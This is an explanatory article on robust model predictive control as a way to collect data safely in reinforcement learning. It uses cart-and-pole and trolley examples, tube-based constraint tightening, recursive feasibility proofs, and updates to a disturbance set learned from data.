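# Model predictive control with worst-case safety guarantees for collecting data in reinforcement learning

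## Why learning on a physical system needs safe data collection

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer controls a machine using a model of it. At every time step, the controller uses the model to optimise a short plan, carries out the plan's first action, measures the result and plans again. Robust MPC keeps the machine within stated limits despite errors in the model's predictions, provided these errors stay inside a set that the engineer fixes beforehand. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used MPC since the 1980s, and control theorists published on robust versions in the same decade. The use of MPC in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, came much later.

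A learning program needs data on actions whose effects it cannot yet predict, and on a physical machine a bad trial can bend a shaft or injure a bystander. A robust MPC controller limits which trials are run by allowing an action only if, for every error in the assumed set, the machine can still be kept within its limits afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning on a cart and pole

One example of a physical system is a cart on a two-metre rail with a pole hinged on top. A motor pushes the cart left or right fifty times a second to keep the pole upright. Control researchers often use this machine as a test case. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) solve a learning task on one in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*.

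Four numbers make up the *state* $x$ of the machine: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The *action* $u$, which control engineers call the input, is the force of the motor. After each step the learner receives a *cost* $c(x,u)$, say the square of the pole's angle. (Much of the literature uses a reward, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the learner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost from a starting state $x$:

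$$V^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(x_t,\pi(x_t))\;\Big|\;x_0=x\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight and keeps the sum finite.

The learner isn't told which push was right. The feedback only measures how good the chosen action was, so the learner has to try other actions to find out whether they are better, as Li (2022) explains in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*. *Exploration* means choosing actions to gain information instead of immediate performance. In the simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, the learner takes the action that currently looks best with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random one otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cart's motor would give about five random pushes every second. Zanon and Gros (2019) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* that the learning problem is generally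 not well posed unless some of the data come from deviating from the current best policy.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues list this difficulty, which they call safe exploration, as a research problem in AI safety and note that it already had a sizable literature. Their example is a robot helicopter that may fly into the ground while it experiments. Random exploration does nothing to prevent this, and neither do methods that assume untried actions will turn out well. More systematic exploration could do greater harm, because consistently following a bad plan can take the machine into more dangerous situations than random actions would.

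### Why a penalty comes too late

A large penalty for hitting the end of the rail does not prevent the first collision if the learner starts without a model, a simulator or recorded demonstrations. Such a learner estimates costs from its own experience, so the penalty enters its estimates only after a collision. The designer can make the cost rise well before the end of the rail so that the learner encounters it earlier, but this still doesn't limit how far the cart may go while the learner is updating its estimates.

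Zanon and Gros write that heavy penalties produce a policy that *tends* not to violate the constraints. They see three ways to get a safer one: collect data on the real system and accept catastrophic events, run a large number of simulations on a model, or model the system's uncertainty explicitly. Simulation removes much of the danger, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. Robust MPC takes the third approach.

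The trouble comes mainly from having to learn the penalty by experience. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that a planner with a model can use penalties safely. In convex problems (those with no misleading local optima), a large enough penalty gives exactly the same solution as a strict limit whenever the limit can be met. The same tutorial states that model-free reinforcement learning, which works without a model of the dynamics, has no intrinsic guarantee.

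### Planning with limits

A *constraint* is a stated limit on the state or the input, and engineers write it as

$$g(x,u)\le 0.$$

For the cart, the constraints might be that its position stays within 1 metre of the centre and that the motor force stays below its maximum. A cart that meets these constraints now may still be unable to meet them later. For example, a cart that is 10 centimetres from the end of the rail and moving outwards at 1 metre per second violates neither constraint. But if it can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so it will hit the end whatever the controller does. Balancing the pole increases the distance it needs, because the cart first has to speed up briefly so that the pole leans backwards before it can slow down without dropping it. A hard-coded rule that brakes near the end of the rail may therefore act too late,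 so the controller has to look ahead.

MPC does so at every step $k$. It takes the measured state $x_k$ and a model $f$ that predicts the next state, and solves

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{H-1}}\;\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}c(z_i,v_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_0=x_k,\;\; z_{i+1}=f(z_i,v_i),\;\; g(z_i,v_i)\le 0.$$

Here $z_i$ and $v_i$ are the planned states and actions, and $H$ is the horizon, which for the cart might be 25 steps, or half a second. The controller applies only $v_0$. A fiftieth of a second later, it measures the state and solves the problem again, so each new plan corrects for any error in the last prediction.

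Two gaps remain before this amounts to a safety guarantee. One is that the model is never exact. Write the true next state as the prediction plus an error:

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)+w_k,\qquad w_k\in\mathbb{W}.$$

The *disturbance set* $\mathbb{W}$ is the set that the engineer assumes to contain every such error, whether it comes from friction, a gust of air or a pole slightly heavier than its data sheet. *Robust constraint satisfaction* means meeting the constraints for every disturbance in that set:

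$$g(x_k,u_k)\le 0\quad\text{for all }k\text{ and every sequence }w_0,w_1,\dots\text{ in }\mathbb{W}.$$

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the common way to achieve this. The planner uses a model without disturbances, while a simple feedback controller steers the real machine back towards the plan. Together they keep the real trajectory inside a *tube*, a sequence of sets around the planned trajectory. The planner leaves room for the tube by using stricter limits than the real ones, which is called *constraint tightening*. For example, if the tube extends 5 centimetres to either side and the real limit is 1 metre, the planner uses a limit of 95 centimetres.

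The other gap is that the plan stops after half a second, and an optimiser that sees no further may well leave the cart in the hopeless position described above. Every plan must therefore end in a *terminal set* $\mathbb{X}_f$, where a known *backup controller* $\pi_b$ can take over and keep the system safe indefinitely. In the usual form, for every state $x$ in $\mathbb{X}_f$,

$$g(x,\pi_b(x))\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad f(x,\pi_b(x))+w\in\mathbb{X}_f\;\text{ for all }w\in\mathbb{W}.$$

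For the cart, the terminal set could contain the states in which it moves slowly near the middle with the pole almost upright, and an ordinary balancing controller could be the backup. Koller and colleagues require slightly less. Their backup controller may let the system leave the terminal set, as long as the system never breaks a constraint afterwards.

With these parts in place, a safe plan now implies a safe plan at the next step. The name for this property is *recursive feasibility*. Let $\mathbb{F}$ be the set of states from which the planner can find a plan that meets the tightened constraints and ends in the terminal set, and let $\kappa(x)$ be the action it then applies. The property reads

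$$x\in\mathbb{F}\;\Rightarrow\; f(x,\kappa(x))+w\in\mathbb{F}\quad\text{for all }w\in\mathbb{W}.$$

Without disturbances, a valid plan for the new state can be made by removing the action already carried out from the old plan and appending one action of the backup controller. With disturbances, the new state differs from the predicted one, so the designer has to choose the margins so that a plan adjusted in this way is still valid. By induction, one safe plan at the start then ensures that there is a safe plan at every later step. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the same idea in its helicopter example, where diving towards the ground is acceptable as long as the helicopter is known to be able to pull out in time.

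This argument holds whatever the plan optimises, so the designer can replace the cost function with a measure of how informative a trial would be, or let a separate learner propose actions and have a *safety filter* check each one and change it if necessary. This makes robust MPC useful for collecting data. A controller that stays in the terminal set is also safe, and Koller and colleagues rely on one to gather the first measurements while the model is still poor, but it yields little information about the rest of the rail. The safe exploration problem is to collect useful data outside that set without violating a constraint, while the model is at its worst. A poor model requires a large disturbance set, which widens the tube and tightens the limits, so the controller forbids many actions that would have been safe. Brunke and colleagues name this *conservatism* as the usual reason for the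 poor performance of robust MPC, and learning from data is the main way to reduce it.

### Three meanings of "safe during learning"

Papers can mean different things by safety during learning. A *worst-case guarantee* is a proof of robust constraint satisfaction as defined above: no violation at any step, for any disturbance in $\mathbb{W}$. It depends on $\mathbb{W}$ being correct, and it makes sense only if the disturbances are bounded, as Zanon and Gros stress. This rules out Gaussian noise, which can take arbitrarily large values. Some reinforcement learning papers instead require constraints to hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes several versions of this requirement, including one where the constraint applies at every step and another where the total cost of each run must stay within a fixed budget.

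A *high-probability guarantee* allows a small chance $\delta$ that something goes wrong at some point:

$$\Pr\big[\,g(x_t,u_t)\le 0\ \text{ for all }t\,\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Koller and colleagues settle for this form because their knowledge of the system comes from noisy observations. Methods that learn the model error statistically typically give this kind of guarantee. They may use a *Gaussian process*, for instance, which models an unknown function and gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. Because "for all $t$" is inside the brackets, the probability applies to the whole run. Many controllers satisfy only the weaker condition that the probability of a violation at each step, taken alone, is at most $\delta$. If the steps are independent and each is safe with probability 99%, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is $0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$, or about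 one run in 23,000. For the cart, 1,000 steps last twenty seconds. A 99% chance of safety over the whole run would require a per-step probability of about 99.999%.

Real steps are rarely independent, since a cart in a bad position tends to stay in one for a while. The chance of a run without violations can then be much higher than the product suggests, up to 99% if the violations all fall in the same runs. It can also be zero, so the per-step figure alone is not enough to determine it.

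The length of a "run" also matters. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the robot to stay in its safe set throughout one episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is a much better condition than a per-step one, but if a learner practises for 1,000 episodes on the real machine, the allowed risk accumulates over episodes just as it would over steps.

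The weakest of the three meanings is common in reinforcement learning, under the name of constrained Markov decision process. The designer assigns a safety cost $c_s$ to violations and requires its expected total to stay below a threshold $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}c_s(x_t,u_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Suppose a policy may cause at most $d=1$ violation per run on average. A policy that causes no violations in 99 runs and 100 in the next meets this requirement. Koller and colleagues object that such a rule allows arbitrarily large and frequent violations, because an average does not restrict the spread around it. An average may be what an engineer cares about for gearbox wear, but it is clearly the wrong quantity to limit for collisions with people.

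A constraint on expected cost can also bound the probability of any violation. If every violating step costs 1 and the designer sets $d=\delta$, the probability of any violation in the run is at most $\delta$, because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps. But bounding the probability by $\delta$ does not bound the expected cost by $\delta$. For example, a policy that violates the constraint in a fraction $\delta$ of its runs, for 100 steps each time, has an expected cost of $100\delta$. Mestres and colleagues likewise conclude that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

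The phrase "with high probability" is easy to misread in a theorem about expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the algorithm selects during learning keeps its *expected* cost below the threshold. The paper states that individual trajectories may still exceed the threshold.

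## What can be proved when the disturbance bound is known

If the dynamics are linear and the disturbance set $\mathbb{W}$ is correct, robust MPC meets every constraint at every step, and the proof does not depend on the planner's objective. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa published the method in 2001 in *Systems with persistent disturbances*. Zanon and Gros built their learning scheme on it. Their learner explores by changing the planner's objective but not its constraints.

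### Planning with a tube

The system is

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+w_k,\qquad w_k\in\mathbb{W},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are known matrices. The state must stay in a set $\mathbb{X}$ and the input in a set $\mathbb{U}$. All three sets are bounded, and in practice they are usually polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat sides, such as boxes.

A one-dimensional example is small enough to check by hand. In each step, a motor moves a trolley along a rail by a distance $u$, and the wind moves it by up to 0.1 in either direction:

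$$x^+=x+u+w,\qquad |w|\le 0.1,\quad |x|\le 1,\quad |u|\le 0.5.$$

The planner uses the *nominal model*, which is the same equation without the disturbance: $z_{i+1}=Az_i+Bv_i$, starting from the measured state $z_0=x_k$. The real trolley will drift away from this plan. The planner therefore assumes that a feedback controller with gain $K$ will correct part of the error at each later step:

$$u=v_i-K(x-z_i).$$

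Subtracting the nominal model from the real system shows how the error $e_i=x-z_i$ develops. It follows $e_{i+1}=(A-BK)e_i+w$, so the sets of possible errors are

$$\mathbb{E}_0=\{0\},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{i+1}=(A-BK)\,\mathbb{E}_i\oplus\mathbb{W},$$

where $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. These sets, placed around the planned states, form the tube.

With $K=0.5$, the trolley's correction is $-0.5e$. Half of the error remains after each step, and the wind adds at most 0.1. The error is at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. It never exceeds 0.2, because $0.5\times 0.2+0.1=0.2$. Without feedback, the bound would grow by 0.1 each step, and the tube would fill the whole rail after ten steps.

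In this version of the method, the correction is used only in planning. The error is zero at the first step, so the controller applies $v_0$ uncorrected, then measures the state and plans again. Zanon and Gros include $K$ because any controller that keeps measuring the state will compensate for later disturbances, and leaving this out would make the plan far too cautious.

The planner now needs stricter limits. Write $\mathbb{X}\ominus\mathbb{E}_i$ for the set of points that stay in $\mathbb{X}$ whichever error in $\mathbb{E}_i$ is added to them. The tightened constraints are

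$$z_i\in\mathbb{X}\ominus\mathbb{E}_i,\qquad v_i\in\mathbb{U}\ominus(-K\mathbb{E}_i),\qquad i=0,\dots,H-1.$$

The input limits shrink too, because the planner must reserve some of the motor's range for the corrections. With a horizon of $H=3$, the trolley's planned position must stay within 0.9 after one step and 0.85 after two. Its three planned inputs must stay within 0.5, 0.45 and 0.425, respectively.

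The engineer can compute these margins before the run. For each limit, the margin is the largest amount by which any sequence of disturbances can push the system towards it. When $\mathbb{W}$ is a polytope, the margin can be found with a linear program that splits into one small problem per time step. For the position after three steps, the latest gust contributes 0.1 to the margin, the one before it 0.05 and the earliest 0.025. The optimisation the controller solves during the run is then no larger than in ordinary MPC.

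The plan must also end in the terminal set $\mathbb{X}_f$. Zanon and Gros use $u=-Kx$ as the backup controller, with the same $K$ as in the tube. The conditions on the terminal set then become, for every $x\in\mathbb{X}_f$ and $w\in\mathbb{W}$,

$$x\in\mathbb{X},\qquad -Kx\in\mathbb{U},\qquad (A-BK)x+w\in\mathbb{X}_f.$$

Control theorists call a set with the last of these properties *robustly invariant*. The trolley's terminal set can be the whole permitted stretch of rail, $|x|\le 1$. From any point in this set, the backup controller needs an input of at most 0.5, and the next position is at most $0.5\times 1+0.1=0.6$ from the centre. The planned final state must leave room for the tube, so the last constraint is $z_H\in\mathbb{X}_f\ominus\mathbb{E}_H$, which for the trolley is $|z_3|\le 0.825$.

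A larger gain makes the tube narrower but can shrink the terminal set. With $K=1$, the trolley's error would never exceed 0.1, but the backup input $-x$ would exceed the motor's limit at any position beyond 0.5, so the terminal set would shrink to $|x|\le 0.5$. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) recommends a large terminal set, because a small one leaves fewer states from which the planner can find a plan. A longer horizon can make up for this by giving the plan more steps to reach the terminal set. Smith (2022), in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, chooses the feedback before the run to minimize the margins.

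### The proof of recursive feasibility

Suppose that at time $k$ the planner has a plan $v_0,\dots,v_{H-1}$ with states $z_0,\dots,z_H$ that meets all the tightened constraints. After the controller applies $v_0$ and the disturbance $w_k$ occurs, the new state is $x_{k+1}=z_1+w_k$. This state is within its limits because $z_1\in\mathbb{X}\ominus\mathbb{W}$. The remaining step is to show that another valid plan starts from $x_{k+1}$. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) gives the full argument.

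First shift the old plan forward by one step. Its first state is now $z_1$, which differs from the real state by $w_k$, so correct the remaining plan with the feedback controller. After $i$ steps, $(A-BK)^iw_k$ is left of the difference:

$$z'_i=z_{i+1}+(A-BK)^i w_k,\qquad i=0,\dots,H-1,$$
$$v'_i=v_{i+1}-K(A-BK)^i w_k,\qquad i=0,\dots,H-2.$$

These states and inputs satisfy the nominal model. The shifted plan is one input short, so the backup controller supplies the last input, $v'_{H-1}=-Kz'_{H-1}$, which leads to the final state $z'_H=(A-BK)z'_{H-1}$.

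Next check the state constraints. The error sets have the property that

$$\mathbb{E}_{i+1}=\mathbb{E}_i\oplus(A-BK)^i\,\mathbb{W}.$$

The old plan's margin at step $i+1$ therefore allowed for any element of $\mathbb{E}_i$ plus any element of $(A-BK)^i\mathbb{W}$. The correction to the state is an element of $(A-BK)^i\mathbb{W}$, so it uses up that part of the margin and leaves $\mathbb{E}_i$, exactly the margin required at step $i$ of the new plan. For the trolley, the margin at the second step was 0.15. The correction uses at most 0.05, which leaves at least the 0.1 that the new plan requires there. The same calculation, with each error multiplied by $-K$, covers the inputs $v'_0,\dots,v'_{H-2}$.

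The old plan's final state becomes the second-to-last state of the new plan. It was in $\mathbb{X}_f\ominus\mathbb{E}_H$, so after the correction it is in $\mathbb{X}_f\ominus\mathbb{E}_{H-1}$. Because the terminal set lies inside $\mathbb{X}$, this state also meets its constraint.

The appended action and the new final state still need to be checked. For every error $e\in\mathbb{E}_{H-1}$, the point $z'_{H-1}+e$ lies in the terminal set. The backup controller's input there, $-K(z'_{H-1}+e)$, is within $\mathbb{U}$, so $v'_{H-1}$ meets its tightened limit. The next state, $(A-BK)(z'_{H-1}+e)+w$, is again in the terminal set for every $w\in\mathbb{W}$. Together these next states make up $z'_H\oplus\mathbb{E}_H$, so $z'_H\in\mathbb{X}_f\ominus\mathbb{E}_H$. The new plan therefore meets every constraint, and by induction a valid plan exists at every later step.

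The trolley example shows that the tightened limits leave little unnecessary margin. Suppose the trolley is at 0.7, follows a plan that touches every tightened position limit, and is then hit by the strongest possible gust toward the limit, $w=0.1$.

| Step $i$ | Position limit | Input limit | Old plan: position, input | New plan: position, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7, +0.2 | 1.0, −0.1 |
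| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9, −0.05 | 0.9, −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.85, −0.025 | 0.85, −0.425 |
| 3 | 0.825 | none | 0.825, none | 0.425, none |

The gust pushes the trolley to the end of its permitted range. The new plan still meets every limit, but its first three positions and its last input are exactly at their limits.

The proof only needs one valid plan to exist, so the controller does not have to use this new one. The planner solves its optimisation again and will usually find a better plan. But the new plan takes only a few matrix multiplications to compute, so a controller can fall back on it when the optimiser does not finish in time. Control theorists still prove recursive feasibility this way. For instance, *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) shifts the old inputs and outputs by one step and appends one action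 of the terminal controller.

### Which inputs are safe

The learner can choose any first input that begins a valid plan. For the trolley at $x=0.7$, these inputs range from $-0.5$ to 0.2. The lower end is the motor's limit, and the upper end comes from the position limit of 0.9 for the next step. From 0.9, the planner can still meet the later limits of 0.85 and 0.825. An input of 0.21 would be unsafe because a gust of 0.1 would take the trolley to 1.01.

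If the wind can move the trolley by up to 0.2, the error bounds double to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The next planned position must then stay within 0.8, and the upper end of the safe range falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 may be harmless on a calm day, but the controller now forbids them, so the learner gets no data on them. If the wind could move the trolley by more than 0.5, it would be stronger than the motor, and no controller could give a worst-case guarantee.

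The range also depends on the type of tube. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues, 2021) compares the growing margins described above with the other common version, which applies the largest margin at every step. For the trolley, this margin is 0.2 on the position and 0.1 on the input. In return, the plan may start anywhere within 0.2 of the measured position, and the controller applies $v_0-K(x-z_0)$.

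Zanon and Gros (2021) prove in *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations* that growing margins allow everything constant margins allow, and sometimes more. At $x=0.7$, both versions allow the trolley the same range of inputs. At $x=0.4$, growing margins allow inputs up to 0.5, while constant margins allow them only up to 0.4, although 0.5 is safe. Sieber and colleagues go further and optimise the tube together with the plan, so the tube's shape can suit the situation.

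### Exploration by a changed objective

A simple way to explore would be to draw a random input from the safe set. For the trolley this is easy, but in general nobody has an explicit description of that set. An input belongs to it if a valid sequence of later inputs exists, and the planner's constraints express this only indirectly. Zanon and Gros therefore let the optimiser do the work. They keep all the constraints of the robust problem and add a term to its objective:

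$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{H-1}}\;J(z,v)+\rho\,\|v_0-q\|\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{H-1}}\;J(z,v)+q^{\top}v_0.$$

Here $J$ is the usual cost of the plan and $q$ is a random vector. The term $\rho\|v_0-q\|$ pulls the first input towards $q$, with a strength set by the weight $\rho$. The linear term $q^{\top}v_0$ pushes the first input in a random direction.

Suppose the trolley is at 0.7 and the pull toward $q$ is strong. The controller applies $q=-0.3$ unchanged, but replaces $q=0.4$ with 0.2, the nearest safe input. With a weaker pull, it applies a compromise between $q$ and the input that minimises the usual cost.

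The proof does not depend on the objective. It starts from a plan that meets the constraints and constructs another one, and neither has to be optimal. The objective only determines which valid plan the controller uses, and every valid plan leads to a state with another valid plan. The learner can therefore change the objective at every step, at random or in response to its data, even to one that rewards dangerous behavior. If the objective is to get as far to the right as possible, the trolley's planned next position is always 0.9 once it is near that end, and its real position then varies between 0.8 and 1.

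Other researchers use this freedom to choose informative trials. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the cost with the negative sum of the model's uncertainties along the plan, so the optimiser favours the states and inputs where the model is most uncertain, within the constraints.

*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) uses a separate optimisation for each of the two tasks. One computes a tube that allows for any extra input from a fixed set, and the other chooses inputs within that tube to maximise a measure of information. A simple version for the trolley would reserve 0.05 of the motor's range for experiments and treat it as additional wind. The ordinary plan could keep its usual objective, but it would have to allow for disturbances of 0.15 at every step, even at steps without an experiment.

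Because the objective can be chosen freely, Aswani and colleagues predict the cost with a learned model that is continually updated from data. The constraints still use the fixed nominal model and the fixed set $\mathbb{W}$. If the learned model is wrong, the trolley may perform badly, but it stays on its permitted stretch of rail. Using an untrusted learned model in the constraints would require larger margins. If its correction could be as large as 0.05, its predictions could be wrong by as much as 0.15, and the next planned position would have to stay within 0.85 instead of 0.9.

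The constraints affect what some learners can infer from the data. Policy-gradient methods estimate how the cost changes when the input moves slightly away from the current policy, and adjust the policy accordingly. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) shows that hard constraints distort the statistics of these deviations. Suppose the trolley's policy already chooses 0.2 at $x=0.7$, and the learner requests random deviations between $-0.1$ and 0.1. The planner cuts every positive deviation to zero, so the average deviation is $-0.025$ instead of zero. A formula that assumes an average of zero can then give a biased estimate, and Gros and Zanon derive corrections for this. Q-learning, which estimates the cost of each action in each state, can use the constrained data directly.

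### What the theorem states and assumes

The result is a worst-case guarantee. If a valid plan exists at the start, then a valid plan exists at every later step, and the real state and input meet their constraints for every sequence of disturbances in $\mathbb{W}$. This holds for any rule that selects among the valid plans. It rests on the following premises:

- The set $\mathbb{W}$ contains every difference between the real next state and the nominal prediction, for all permitted states and inputs. The real system may be nonlinear, but the nonlinearity then counts as a disturbance. If the trolley's motor sometimes falls short by 10%, the error is 0.05 at full power, and the bound has to rise from 0.1 to 0.15 even for small inputs.
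- The controller measures the whole state. Aswani and colleagues allow for bounded measurement noise by enlarging $\mathbb{W}$. For a position sensor with errors of up to 0.02, the change between two measurements is uncertain by a further 0.04, so the trolley's bound rises to 0.14. The limit on the measured position also has to fall to 0.98, because the real position may be 0.02 further out.
- A robustly invariant terminal set exists, and the engineer can compute it or a suitable approximation. For large disturbances there may be no such set.
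- The controller always applies the first input of a plan that meets the tightened constraints. The plan need not be optimal.
- The model, the feedback gain, the constraints and $\mathbb{W}$ stay the same throughout the run.

The tightened constraints are essential for safety. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds the same kind of random linear term to an MPC objective and notes that a valid plan does not by itself make the real system safe. Without tightening, the planner would allow the trolley at 0.7 to apply 0.3, which puts the planned position at exactly 1, and a gust could push the real trolley to 1.1.

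The theorem also does not show that the system settles. With the usual quadratic cost, the method of Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa brings the state into the smallest robustly invariant set around the target, which for the trolley is $|x|\le 0.2$. That proof depends on the objective, so while the learner explores with a different one, the trolley is only guaranteed to stay within 1 of the centre.

A learner can adjust the objective at any time. But if it changes the model, the feedback gain or $\mathbb{W}$, the margins and the terminal set change too, and the old plan may no longer be valid. Zanon and Gros suggest accepting such an update only if the planner can still find a plan from the current state, or shrinking the update until it can. Once a valid plan exists under the new settings, the induction starts again from there.

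## What can be proved when the disturbance set is learned from data

An engineer seldom knows the disturbance set exactly. The guarantee does not hold if the set is too small, and the controller rejects harmless actions if it is too large. Zanon and Gros therefore let the learner adjust $\mathbb{W}$ during the run, as long as $\mathbb{W}$ always contains every prediction error recorded so far. The worst-case guarantee then becomes probabilistic, because a future error may be larger than all past ones.

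### The planner as policy and value function

Many reinforcement learning programs represent their policy with a neural network. Zanon and Gros use the robust MPC problem itself. Its adjustable parameters $\theta$ can include the weights in the cost, the matrices $A$ and $B$, a constant offset $b$ in the model, the feedback gain $K$ and the sides of the set $\mathbb{W}$. For a given $\theta$, let

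$$Q_\theta(x,u)=\min_{v}\;J_\theta(z,v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_0=x,\;\;v_0=u\;\text{ and the tightened constraints.}$$

This is the planned cost of applying $u$ now and following the best valid plan afterwards. Minimising it over $u$ gives the value function and the policy:

$$V_\theta(x)=\min_u Q_\theta(x,u),\qquad \pi_\theta(x)=\arg\min_u Q_\theta(x,u).$$

The policy is thus ordinary robust MPC, and $Q_\theta$ and $V_\theta$ are the cost estimates used in Q-learning. Zanon and Gros showed earlier that such a planner can represent the optimal policy exactly, even with a wrong model, if its cost and constraints are flexible enough. In the robust version, this holds only for states from which a valid plan exists.

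The program repeats four operations:

1. The planner solves its problem for the measured state, and the controller applies the first input. To explore, the planner adds a random term to its objective, as before.
2. The controller measures the new state and records the prediction error $w_k=x_{k+1}-(Ax_k+Bu_k+b)$.
3. The learner compares $Q_\theta(x_k,u_k)$ with the cost of the step plus the discounted value of the new state. If the planned cost was 10, the step cost 2 and the new state has a discounted value of 9, the estimate was 1 too low.
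4. The learner works out how $Q_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, changes $\theta$ to reduce the discrepancy and recomputes the margins.

The last operation requires differentiating an optimisation problem, including its margins. For the trolley, raising the wind bound by 0.01 lowers the position limit two steps ahead by 0.015. The solver's Lagrange multipliers already measure how much a slightly stricter limit would worsen the plan's objective, so the derivative takes little extra computation. If the plan touches no limit, the derivative with respect to the wind bound is zero and gives no reason to change the set. In Zanon and Gros's Matlab program, recomputing the margins took about twice as long as planning, but the learner can update less often than the controller acts.

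### The condition on parameter updates

Write the learned set as $\mathbb{W}_\theta=\{w: Mw\le m\}$, where each row of $M$ and $m$ describes one flat side. The update then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\big(c(x_k,u_k)+\gamma V_{\theta_k}(x_{k+1})-Q_\theta(x_k,u_k)\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Mw_j\le m\;\text{ for every recorded error }w_j.$$

A further condition keeps the planner's cost function convex. The learner moves only part of the way from the old parameters to this solution. The condition on the errors is linear in $M$ and $m$, so any point between two admissible sets of parameters is also admissible.

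Without the condition on the errors, this would be ordinary Q-learning. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* describes the result as a hard separation between learning for safety and learning for performance. The recorded errors determine which parameters are admissible, and the learner chooses among them to reduce the cost.

Set-membership identification, which keeps every model that is consistent with the data, typically looks for the smallest set that contains the errors, but that isn't always the best set for a task. A four-sided set cannot fit a round cloud of errors closely on all sides, and for a drone flying beside a wall, a close fit matters most for gusts towards the wall. The learner can accept a larger set overall to get a closer fit there. Gros and Zanon (2021) remark in their lecture *RL and MPC* that adjusting parameters for performance sometimes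 does the opposite of fitting the model to the data.

### Storing only the extreme errors

The cart and pole produces 180,000 transitions an hour, and each has nine numbers: four for the old state, one for the input and four for the new state. Checking every update against all the transitions would soon take too long. With a fixed model, only the four-number error $w_k$ matters. Most errors are also redundant, because any convex set that contains the corners of the errors' *convex hull*, the smallest convex set around them, contains every error. For the trolley, the hull has two corners, the strongest gust in each direction.

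The program doesn't need to construct the sides of the hull to decide whether to keep a new error $\hat w$. It solves a small linear program over the stored corners $w_i$:

$$\zeta=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\sum_i\lambda_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat w=\sum_i\lambda_iw_i.$$

If zero lies in the hull, then $\hat w$ is inside it exactly when $\zeta\le 1$. Suppose the trolley's corners are $-0.07$ and $0.09$. An error of $0.045$ gives $\zeta=0.5$, so the program discards it. An error of $0.108$ gives $\zeta=1.2$, so it becomes a new corner. Zanon and Gros prove that no smaller selection of the data preserves the condition on the updates, although the number of corners can still grow without limit.

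The hull itself would be the least conservative choice for $\mathbb{W}_\theta$, but it usually has too many sides for fast planning. In a simulated system with two state variables, the hull had 28 sides, and the planner used a four-sided set containing it.

This saving depends on keeping $A$ and $B$ fixed. If the learner changes them to $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$, and the offset to $\tilde b$, each error changes by

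$$\tilde w_k-w_k=(A-\tilde A)x_k+(B-\tilde B)u_k+b-\tilde b,$$

which depends on the state and input at the time. Suppose the trolley's program stored an error of 0.09, recorded at an input of $-0.5$, and discarded one of 0.06, recorded at an input of 0.5. If the learner now lowers the assumed effect of the motor from 1 to 0.9, the stored error becomes 0.04 and the discarded one 0.11. The hull of the stored errors no longer covers the data. A learner that adjusts $A$ or $B$ must therefore keep every transition and recompute all the errors. Changing $b$ only shifts the hull, and changing $K$ leaves it as it is.

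Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2023), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, criticise the fixed linear model because the learner cannot improve it and it can harm both performance and safety on a strongly nonlinear system.

### Updates that leave no valid plan

Switching from the old parameters to the new ones can be unsafe even if each defines a safe controller. For example, the cart from the first section, without its pole, is moving towards the end of the rail at 1 metre per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the learned set allows for gusts that reduce this deceleration by 0.5, the cart needs 14.3 centimetres to stop. An update that raises the allowance to 1 increases the distance to 16.7 centimetres. A cart 15 centimetres from the end therefore loses its valid plan when the parameters are updated.

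Besides waiting until a valid plan exists and taking a smaller step, Zanon and Gros suggest making feasibility a condition of the update. They had no such failures in their own simulations. *Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees* (Gros and Zanon, 2020) presents the theory.

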